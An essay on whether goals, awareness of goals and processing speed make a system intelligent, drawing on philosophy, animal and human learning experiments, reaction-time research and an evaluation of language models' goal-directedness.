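Many philosophers think that a goal is an inner state that causes behaviour, rather than a device for predicting it. Two people may take what looks like the same walk to the station every morning for years, one to catch a train and the other to buy coffee. On the causal view, they have different goals because different desires make them walk. If a system had a goal whenever ascribing one helped to predict its behaviour, a machine that looked up all its replies in an enormous table would have goals, even if nothing inside it represented them.

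The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives two reasons to consider a system's inner states as well as its behaviour when deciding whether it has a goal. A marble that rolls down the side of a bowl reliably comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would call that its goal. And a salmon can swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so the goal can't just be whatever outcome the behaviour achieves. Okasha argues that the same behaviour is consistent with many different goals. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The representation need not be conscious, and experiments are needed to tell whether a particular animal has one.

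The two views are closer than they seem. Dennett argues that his test puts strong constraints on what a system is like inside. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so saying that its goal concerns heat is rather arbitrary. If engineers also enable it to see when occupants are shivering, give it some knowledge of geography and have it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, there are far fewer other jobs it could do. Saying that it is trying to keep this room warm is then much less arbitrary. The thermostat needs a complicated inner structure for this, even though the test only concerns its behaviour.

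*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test falls between the two views. The stone fails because it would lie still whatever the effect. A mouse passes if it learns to turn left when turning right no longer leads to cheese. On a strict reading, a thermostat also fails, because it would keep closing its switch whenever the room was cold, even if someone rewired it so that closing the switch cooled the room.

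### Telling one goal from another

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor inner states can settle what a system's goal is. Its main argument is that the same behaviour can fit both broader and more specific goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it may want it now or later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. One can always add another condition to a goal, and if that condition held every time anyone watched, the old goal and the new one predict the same observed behaviour.

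An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They rewarded a simulated agent in a small grid world for reaching any square in a goal region, and enlarged the region to make the task easier. The agent followed the best policy for this reward. As the region grew, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards the reward fell, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. But goal-directedness stayed high when the measuring algorithm could search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent went to the nearest rewarded squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal of reaching any square in the region.

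Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, examine a policy's internals but still rely on the intentional stance. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. They object that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different internal states. They also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

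Rajcic and Søgaard support the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because the networks only sorted data points into classes, which is very different from pursuing a goal, and the classifier was given their weights rather than their activity. Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge the weakness, saying that the type of classifier may explain the result.

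The argument about fine specification is stronger, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If two goals have made the same predictions so far, an experimenter can often find a situation where their predictions differ, for example by offering the mouse yellow soap. No finite series of tests will rule out every finer goal, but the same is true of most hypotheses in science. And once an observer has stated the candidate goals and what counts as behaviour, there is a fact about which goal predicts best. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) makes the more moderate claim that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and that it may be impossible even in principle to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Dennett accepts much of this. He allows that two interpretations of a person may be about equally good,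 with no fact about which is right.

Not knowing what a system wants is only a limited problem for a goal-based definition of intelligence. To judge how good a mouse is at getting cheese, we have to specify cheese as the goal, but we don't have to know whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things.

### Natural selection

Natural selection produces eyes and wings that look like the work of somebody with a goal. Okasha holds that evolution itself has no goal, although many of the organisms it produces do. Evolution's lack of a goal is easy to explain if goals are inner states, because nothing represented the eye before it evolved. It is harder to explain on Dennett's test, because we can predict a great deal by supposing that natural selection wants organisms to leave as many offspring as possible.

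Treating natural selection as if its goal were to produce fertile organisms sometimes leads to wrong predictions. Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but the variant spreads because it gets into a larger share of the sperm that remain. The mechanism of natural selection is that variants that make more copies of themselves become more common. This explains both why organisms are usually well designed and why the fruit fly variant spreads, and it takes no longer to state than the goal does. Ascribing a goal to natural selection is therefore a convenient shorthand that adds little to the mechanism.

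An organism's goal can also differ from the advantage that made its behaviour evolve. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest their goal is to keep the light around them constant, but Okasha thinks the evolutionary advantage is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Under a lamp, plankton could achieve their goal and still be eaten. Albus takes the ultimate goal of living things to be propagating their genes, so by his standard these plankton would have acted badly.

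Parasites are an even clearer example. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb contributes positively to the fluke's reproduction and negatively to the ant's.

### Whose goal counts?

A calculator serves the goals of whoever presses the keys, such as an accountant who wants to know the total of a column of figures. The calculator itself has no goal that would help anyone predict what it displays, because its design is enough to predict that.

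One could exclude calculators by counting only a system's own goals. Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, argue that a generally intelligent system will probably need to pursue its own agenda. But a system without one might still be intelligent in a narrow way. There are also other explanations of why calculators don't seem intelligent. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang argues that conventional computers don't seem intelligent, even though they solve many problems better than people do, because they lack qualities such as flexibility and originality. Giving a calculator its own goal of adding numbers wouldn't make it flexible or original.

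Counting only a system's own goals would also wrongly exclude some advisers. The retired dispatcher's advice to the van driver was intelligent, even though the dispatcher had no stake in the delivery. Counting anyone's goals is better, and it means that a calculator has a little intelligence, limited to arithmetic.

Counting goals held by someone other than the system broadens the definition, so it needs limits. A stone that holds a door open, unlike one lying in a field, contributes to the goal of the person who put it there, because the door would otherwise swing shut. McCarthy's restriction to computation excludes the stone but not the calculator. The goal must also be fixed independently of the behaviour. Otherwise wherever the courier ends up can be treated as the goal, and wandering to the gasworks again counts as a complete success.

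A system can therefore be intelligent without having any goals of its own. This means we can't predict what it would do if left alone from how well it serves a stated goal. We need to know whether it has a goal, in Dennett's sense or the causal sense, and what that goal is.

A goal can also pass from one agent to another. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some systems take instructions, and that we can see how goal-directed these systems are only if we include the instruction in the description of the goal. Someone who followed a courier for a month without reading the parcel labels would see rides in every direction and might conclude that the courier had no destination in mind. If they read the labels, they would see that nearly every ride leads to the right address. The senders chose those addresses, but each address is also the courier's goal during the ride.

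## Does awareness of the goal make a system more intelligent?

A courier can bring a parcel to the right address without reading the label. The route courier and the rulebook courier only follow turns, whereas the map courier uses the address to choose them. Systems can have a goal in at least four ways:

- A built-in goal is one that a mechanism serves without representing it. The route courier's turns lead to the address because whoever chose them had it in mind.
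- A guiding goal is one that the system represents and uses to choose its actions, as the map courier does.
- A reportable goal is one that the system can state. Asked where the parcel is going, the map courier can say "12 Mill Lane, by noon".
- A revisable goal is one that the system can examine and change. A courier who learns that the parcel contains medicine, and that the patient is now in hospital, may decide to go there instead.

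Goal awareness begins with a guiding goal, meaning one represented in a way that can guide, stop or change action. This awareness need not be conscious. A rat can act on a goal that it can't report. A system can also have a later item on the list without an earlier one, as when people report a rule that has no effect on what they do.

### Drever's dim awareness

Drever's minimal condition for intelligence is a dim awareness that one's behaviour bears on an objective. This requires a guiding goal. A built-in goal is not enough, since the route courier may be unaware that the turns lead anywhere in particular. The goal need not be reportable, because Drever applies the condition to animals too.

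Drever used awareness only to mark where intelligence begins. In his full dictionary entry, which Legg and Hutter reprint, he calls intelligence indefinable and gives the two least unsatisfactory definitions. The first is the capacity to meet new situations with new adaptive responses. The second is the ability to perform tasks that involve grasping relationships, which require more intelligence when the relationships are more complex or abstract. Neither definition implies that a clearer awareness of the goal makes anyone more intelligent.

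Drever's minimum condition for intelligence is stricter than a goal-based definition, under which a calculator has a little intelligence even though it represents no goal. Under that definition, awareness matters only if it improves the actions a system enables.

### How representing a goal helps

A guiding goal helps the map courier in four ways. If a bridge is closed, the courier can look for another way across, using the address to judge which ways are worth trying. The courier can set subgoals, such as buying a ticket before the 11.20 ferry leaves. The courier can also notice failure. If the town has built a new side street, "left at the third corner" is now wrong, and so is every turn after it. The map courier sees the wrong street name and turns back, while the route courier may find out only when the last turn ends at a wall. Finally, the courier can stop when the job is done. If the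 recipient is on the bridge and takes the parcel there, the map courier goes home, while the route courier keeps following the route.

A system that can report its goal can get help from others. A courier who can name the address can ask for directions or hand the parcel to a colleague. Revising the goal can help or hurt. A courier who takes medicine to the hospital instead of the address on the label fails to follow the label but does what the sender wanted. However, a courier who is free to reconsider the goal may also decide that the parcel isn't worth delivering.

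Goals also combine better than behaviours do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes an imaginary rat that knows the best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals instead, it can work out a new route that collects all three. Goals combine with new knowledge too. A runner who wants to avoid injury, and learns that regular stretching prevents it, has a reason to start stretching.

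How a system represents a goal can matter as much as whether it represents the goal at all. Abel and Ho point out that eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because a person can start with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid.

Subgoals can go wrong. Suppose that a courier earns a point for every block travelled towards the address and loses nothing for moving away. Riding one block forward and one block back earns a point each time, so the best policy is to do this for ever. The remedy is to make the points for a move equal to

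distance before the move − distance after the move.

Riding back now loses the point gained by riding forward, so a loop gains nothing. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 proof that extra rewards must have this general form, a difference between two values, or the best behaviour may change. A subgoal is therefore safe only if something keeps it consistent with the final goal.

Some goals don't fit certain representations. Suppose a courier can cross either of two bridges but must return by the one used on the way out, and the courier's only guide is a fixed score for each crossing. The bridge used on the way out needs the higher score for the return trip, but that could be either bridge, so the scores would have to depend on how the courier went out. Abel and Ho report a general theorem of this kind about rewards that depend only on the current situation. A system that represents its goals in this form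 can't be guided by every goal someone might give it.

### Testing whether a rat acts for the food

A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be acting to get the food, or the food may only have strengthened its tendency to press, in which case the rat's goal is built in. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to distinguish the two.

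1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after eating it. For half the rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the rest it was the other food.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing delivered nothing.

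The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others.

The last step matters because the rats could have learned to stop pressing from the nasty taste if the lever had still delivered food. Without food, the aversion could affect their pressing only if they had already learned that pressing produced that particular food. The comparison group shows that illness alone didn't cause the drop, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

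This procedure, called outcome devaluation, comes close to testing for what Drever described. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal passes only if it knows that the action leads to the outcome and can use the outcome's current value to decide whether to act. Passing doesn't require conscious experience.

A rat's estimate of its goal's value can nevertheless be out of date. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Immediately afterwards, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without reward the next day,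 the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also performed the first action less. It seems that a rat must sometimes taste the food again before it stops setting out to get it.

### Habits in rats and people

A rat with enough training will keep pressing a lever for food that it would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a habit. The animal has linked the response to the situation, which triggers the response whatever the outcome is now worth. In a goal-directed action, the animal has linked the response to its outcome and acts because it wants that outcome.

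Whether an action becomes a habit can depend on how predictable its reward is, as well as on repetition. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food had become unattractive, so pressing had not become a habit. In rats that press freely for long periods, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create one. Bouton and his colleagues then compared rats that earned food in every tone with rats that earned it in only half of them, keeping the number of rewarded presses the same. The rats with predictable food formed a habit, while the others stayed goal-directed.

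Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because when the cue was the appearance of a lever instead of a tone, rats formed habits even if the reward was uncertain. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can also make habitual behaviour goal-directed again.

An animal can fail a devaluation test without having formed a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected, but they were also insensitive after only two or eight. A rat that has hardly begun to learn what the lever does isn't yet pressing it to get the reward, so devaluing the reward doesn't make it press less.

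Habits are surprisingly hard to produce in people through laboratory training. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment had done so. Its participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they had had enough. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal, with six training trials for one group and 99 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the equipment from one wrist and told the students so, but longer training did not make them more likely to keep pressing unnecessarily.

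Two other teams also failed to reproduce the original result and concluded that the task forms habits so quickly that one day is enough for most people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that one of the two outcomes meant a loss, and tested 107 students. The length of training again made no detectable difference to how far the students adjusted. A statistical grouping put 40 of the 52 students with three days of training among those who clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the spoiled outcome as more pleasant. This is good evidence against the idea that one day creates strong habits, but the correlation was modest (0.32), so some students may still have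 formed real habits.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. In that study, the test didn't detect habits either.

Habits appear more clearly when people have to hurry. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four keys to four symbols for 4,000 trials, while another practised for about 40. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. The group with more practice made more errors based on the old arrangement, but only when participants had to answer fast. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did equally well. *Naturally disengaging control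 to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern: people were biased towards the overtrained behaviour at about half a second to one second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. However, the effect depends on the test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, more preparation time made habitual responses rarer when the keys had changed, but more common when the outcome had lost its value.

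Laboratory training may also be too brief and too unlike daily life to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings, whereas experimenters usually pack training into a short period. But the experiments with swapped keys suggest that people often have a practised response ready and hold it back when they have time. A represented goal gives them a reason to hold it back. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in a definition that Legg and Hutter include, made the capacity to inhibit an instinctive adjustment part of intelligence.

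### Knowing a rule and not following it

Representing a goal is no use if the representation doesn't affect what the system does. John Duncan and his colleagues have studied this kind of failure, which they call goal neglect. People understand a task rule and can repeat it, yet don't follow it. Patients with major frontal lobe damage often fail in this way, but so do healthy people.

*Binet's Error* describes Duncan's original task, in which participants see pairs of letters and digits in quick succession. They must read out only the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. The experimenters check beforehand that everyone understands and remembers these instructions.

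Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested 88 people aged 19 to 65, with IQs from 76 to 139. Each person did two tasks, each with five rules for which key to press when shown different arrangements of pictures or shapes. Before each task, the experimenters asked participants about the rules and corrected them until every answer was right. During the task, each display lasted two seconds. The experimenters counted a rule as neglected if a participant followed it on fewer than a quarter of the relevant trials, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

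Participants neglected 28 per cent of the rules, and in 65 per cent of these cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. Their scores on the rule tasks correlated at 0.57 with a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Four better-known tests of short-term memory correlated with it at 0.35 to 0.45. Excluding every rule that a participant had forgotten by the end left the 0.57 correlation unchanged, so forgetting doesn't explain it.

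Duncan and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which people neglected a rule more often when the instructions had included more other rules, even though they knew they could ignore those rules for the time being. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* found that people missed more targets when they had four new rules than when they had two, although only one rule applied at a time. Duncan and colleagues conclude that people have to turn instructions into a mental program that brings up each rule at the right moment, and that fluid intelligence is closely linked to how well they build such programs.

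A correlation of 0.57 means that differences in one score account for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). It doesn't show that being governed by goals makes people intelligent, because building a good mental program might help with both tests, as might quick thinking, since each display vanished after two seconds. But the findings do show that people may fail to act on a goal even when they can state it. A courier who has promised to go by the hospital today, and could repeat the promise at any moment, may still take the usual route instead. This isn't weakness of will, because nothing tempted the courier to go that way.

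### Language models and stated goals

Language models, the AI systems that produce text in response to instructions, can usually restate the goal that a user has given them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models also use their abilities to reach it. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance).

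A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score higher than a strong one.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, so several measurements gave a better estimate than one. To test a model's measuring skill, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if its estimates were always that good. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, that a model with its measuring skill could average 16.8, and that its real towers average 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

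The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking them. This looks very much like goal neglect, although the cause may be different.

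The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell far short of using its abilities fully. On a task that ended with building two towers, the best models used their abilities almost fully, so the shortfall was not a general effect of larger tasks.

These scores are weak evidence about current models, because developers have released much stronger ones since. The method is also limited because it measured only directedness towards the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those trained goals quite well.

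It is also hard to tell a neglected goal from a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, simple programs that try to read from a model's internal activity how it represents its surroundings and which steps it is planning. One can then check whether an action that looks mistaken would make sense if the surroundings were as the model represents them. If so, the model may be pursuing the goal but acting on wrong information.

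### Acting well without thinking about the goal

Skilled people often do well without attending to what they are doing. Bouton says that habits make sense because they leave room in memory for other things. A bicycle courier who no longer has to think about pedaling can watch the traffic, and one who has ridden a route 500 times may ride it faster than someone who checks the map at each corner.

Some psychologists have claimed that people can pursue goals without knowing it. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had come across words such as "win" and "achieve" in one puzzle found more words in later puzzles, apparently without noticing the influence. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2013 and found no such effect. A 2016 analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues, which combined many experiments with such words, found a small average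 effect on behaviour, but averages like this can be too high if researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. The original findings are therefore weak support for unconscious goal pursuit. Even if they were sound, they would show only that a goal can guide people who can't report it, as the food guides the rat, not that people do as well without representing a goal at all.

Practised skill is the better objection, because consulting the goal takes time. Suppose that the route courier arrives by noon on 95 per cent of mornings when the bridge is open and never when it is closed. The map courier stops to plan and arrives on 90 per cent of mornings either way. If the bridge is closed on a proportion c of mornings, the route courier does better overall when

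0.95 × (1 − c) > 0.90,

which is true when c is below about 0.053, or one morning in 19. In a town where bridges hardly ever close, working from the address at every corner makes a courier slightly worse at delivering parcels.

But a courier can know the address without consulting it at every corner. Suppose a third courier rides the memorised route when the bridge is open and gets out the map after reading a notice at the depot that it's closed. If the bridge is closed on one morning in ten, the route courier arrives on time on 85.5 per cent of mornings, the map courier on 90 per cent, and the third courier on 94.5 per cent. Bouton's rats also switched between habit and goal-directed action. They formed habits where the food was predictable, and an unexpected reward could make their behaviour goal-directed again.

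## Does faster processing make a system more intelligent?

Some couriers take longer than others to get out the map. The slow courier makes the same choices as the map courier, but later. They differ only in processing speed, the number of elementary mental or computational steps a system completes per unit of time.

On one view, speed is part of intelligence because goals have deadlines. Finding the right route at one o'clock doesn't help deliver a parcel by noon. Kurzweil's definition includes time among the limited resources an intelligent system uses optimally. Legg and Hutter also include a definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1991), who call intelligence the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space.

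On the other view, speed is a separate resource, like a van. It raises competence, but the slow courier is just as intelligent as the map courier. Legg and Hutter's formal model comes close to this view because the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that needs a year for each move is not penalized for the delay.

Kurzweil's wording fits the second view better than it first appears, because using time optimally is different from completing many steps per second. A slow courier who wastes no steps may still use time optimally. Lenat and Feigenbaum do require speed, but their definition also requires a good method, because even a very fast system can't find a solution by checking every option if the search space is immense.

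### With and without a deadline

Suppose eight routes lead across the town and roadworks have closed all but one. The courier has four minutes to find the open route by checking routes one by one against a list of closures. At one check a minute, the courier can check four routes and has a 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 chance of finding the open one. At two checks a minute, the courier can check all eight and is certain to find it. Without a deadline, the courier would always find it at either speed.

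The contribution of the extra speed therefore depends on the time allowed.

| Time allowed | One check a minute | Two checks a minute | Contribution of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 minutes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 minutes | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 minutes or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Faster thinking also matters less when thinking is a small part of the job. If a delivery takes two minutes of planning and 28 minutes of riding, a courier who thinks twice as fast saves one minute out of 30, and one who plans instantly saves only two.

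Some deadlines are internal, such as having to use each intermediate result in mental arithmetic before forgetting it. Suppose a calculation has five steps, and the first result is needed at the end but fades eight seconds after the calculation begins. Someone who takes one second per step will finish in time, while someone who takes two seconds will have forgotten the first result, however long the examiner is willing to wait. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* mentions the similar possibility that faster people may be better at keeping relevant information in mind. Pencil and paper remove this deadline, as does a computer's memory.

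McCarthy's restriction to computation excludes the van but not speed, because completing more steps per second is a feature of the computation. On his definition, a faster system is more intelligent whenever its speed lets it achieve a goal it would otherwise miss. Without an external or internal deadline, the extra speed adds nothing. The two views therefore disagree less about the couriers than about whether the description of the task should include a deadline, which it should for most real tasks.

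### Speed and method

Speed helps much less when the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. Suppose that a planner has 30 options at each step, roughly as many as a chess player has legal moves. Looking *d* steps ahead means examining 30*ᵈ* sequences. Doubling the planner's speed doubles the number of sequences it can examine in the same time, which adds

log 2 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.2

of a step.

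Now suppose that the planner keeps its old speed but can tell at a glance which half of the options are worth considering. A six-step search with 30 options examines 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. With 15 options, the same effort reaches a depth of

6 × log 30 ÷ log 15 ≈ 7.5 steps.

To search that far by speed alone, the planner would have to run about 185 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that the planner never discards the best option. If it keeps the best option 95 per cent of the time at each step, the chance of keeping it throughout a 7.5-step search is only about 68 per cent. Some methods avoid this risk. In a two-player game, once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. Skipping them never changes the move the program chooses, and if the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can search nearly twice as deep with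 the same effort.

People rely much more than chess computers do on selecting which moves to consider. IBM estimated that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three, yet Deep Blue won their 1997 match by only 3½ to 2½. Kasparov's knowledge of which moves were worth considering nearly made up for a speed disadvantage of more than 60 million to one.

For other tasks, speed helps more. A courier who checks twice as fast can get through a list of closures twice as long in the same time. But a better method can help here too. If four of the eight routes use the north bridge and four use the south bridge, one check may rule out half of them. If every check halves the remaining routes, the slower courier needs only three checks and finds the open route with a minute to spare.

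### Speed and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed human abilities. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could read a book in seconds or write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

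Bostrom illustrates quality by comparing humans with other animals. The difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer doesn't seem to be one of speed. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at one human insight. If it wouldn't, no amount of speed can replace the missing ability. Likewise, recalling the turns twice as fast doesn't help the route courier when the bridge is closed.

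However, speed can lead to quality over time if a system can improve its own methods. Bostrom thinks that either kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other. A fast human-like mind could spend its extra time studying search methods, learn to discard half the options, and then plan further ahead than its speed alone would allow. The distinction between speed and quality is therefore clearest when methods stay fixed, as in the search calculation.

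### Reaction times

Psychologists have long asked whether people with higher test scores simply have faster minds. *Binet's Error* explains the idea by analogy with computers. If a task is so easy that everyone gets it right, perhaps everyone runs the same program and the people with faster processors finish first.

In *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, Deary, Der and Ford (2001) compared reaction times with intelligence test scores in a general-population sample of 900 people aged about 56. In the simple task, participants pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice task, one of four digits appeared and they pressed the matching button. The correlation between reaction time and test scores was −0.31 for the simple task and −0.49 for the four-choice task, meaning that people with higher scores tended to respond faster.

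Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, repeated the tests with 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 or 69. Within each age group, the correlation between reaction time and intelligence scores was between −0.27 and −0.32 for the simple task and between −0.44 and −0.53 for the four-choice task. When they combined the three groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58. Older people were slower and also had lower scores, so combining the ages made the link between speed and scores look stronger than it was among people of the same age.

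Reviews of many studies usually give lower figures. In *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, Sheppard and Vernon (2008) analysed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found a significant relationship between intelligence and speed. For some measures, it tended to be stronger when the speed task was more complex. According to Der and Deary's summary, the review's average correlations ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for reaction time with eight choices.

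One reason for the lower figures is that many samples contain people of similar ability. If everyone in a sample has a high score, it is hard to tell how speed varies with scores. An article in The Psychologist contrasts an average correlation of −0.22 in earlier reviews with −0.49 in the population sample, or about 5 per cent of shared variation with 24 per cent.

Both Scottish studies used the same timed test, which makes the link between speed and intelligence look stronger than it would with an untimed test. The test has 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds per question, so a quick person can score higher by answering more of them. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports that timed and untimed versions of a test usually correlate well, but that a time limit makes the score depend partly on mental speed. The limit can't explain the whole relationship,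 because speed also correlates with scores on untimed reasoning tests.

### Inspection time

Reaction time includes the time needed to move a finger. To exclude that movement, psychologists measure inspection time, which is how long a person has to see something to identify it. Typically, two vertical lines of different lengths appear for a fraction of a second before a pattern covers them. The participant says which line was longer and may take as long as they like to answer. The experimenter finds the shortest exposure at which the participant is reliably right.

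Across studies with more than 4,100 participants, inspection time correlates with intelligence at about −0.30, or −0.51 after corrections for unreliable measurement and similar problems. Inspection time tasks don't require fast responses, so the link doesn't depend on how quickly people can move. It's less clear that inspection time measures only speed. Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, concluded from over 25 years of research that it reflects basic processes that contribute to intelligence, but not the speed of any single mechanism.

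One alternative explanation is attention. Someone who looks away at the wrong moment will miss the lines, however quickly their brain processes images. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) argue that the ability to control attention plays a fundamental part in the link between performance on simple sensory tasks and reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

People's slowest response times correlate more strongly with cognitive ability than their fastest ones do, which also suggests that something other than raw speed matters. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 19 studies with 3,767 participants. Cognitive ability correlated at −0.18 with people's fastest response times, −0.28 with their average times and −0.33 with their slowest. If people differed only in processing speed, a faster person's response times would all be shorter by the same factor, and the correlations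 should be about equal. Lapses of attention would explain the pattern, since they make some responses very slow and leave the rest unchanged. Another possible explanation is that some people gather evidence less efficiently, which may make them only slightly slower on easy trials but much slower on difficult ones.

### Does speed cause higher scores?

Even a strong correlation would not show that speed improves reasoning, because a healthy brain might be both fast and good at reasoning. Following people as they age can help a little. Deary, Cox and Okely, who followed a group of people from age 70 to 82, point out in *Inspection time and intelligence* that if slowing contributes to general mental decline, the two changes must at least be correlated. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, report such a relationship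 for inspection time, but an ageing brain could cause both changes.

A better test is to change people's speed and see whether their intelligence test scores change too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018) by giving participants nicotine through the skin. Each person took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had received. Nicotine shortened reaction times in a memory task and brought forward the P3, a brain response that occurs while a person is evaluating a stimulus. It did not significantly change intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggest that structural features of the brain may affect both.

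This conclusion is too strong for the size of the experiment. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports 47 participants. The p-value for the test scores was 0.078, meaning that if nicotine had no effect on scores, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The estimated effect on test scores (0.05, as a share of variance) was not much smaller than the effect on reaction time (0.08).

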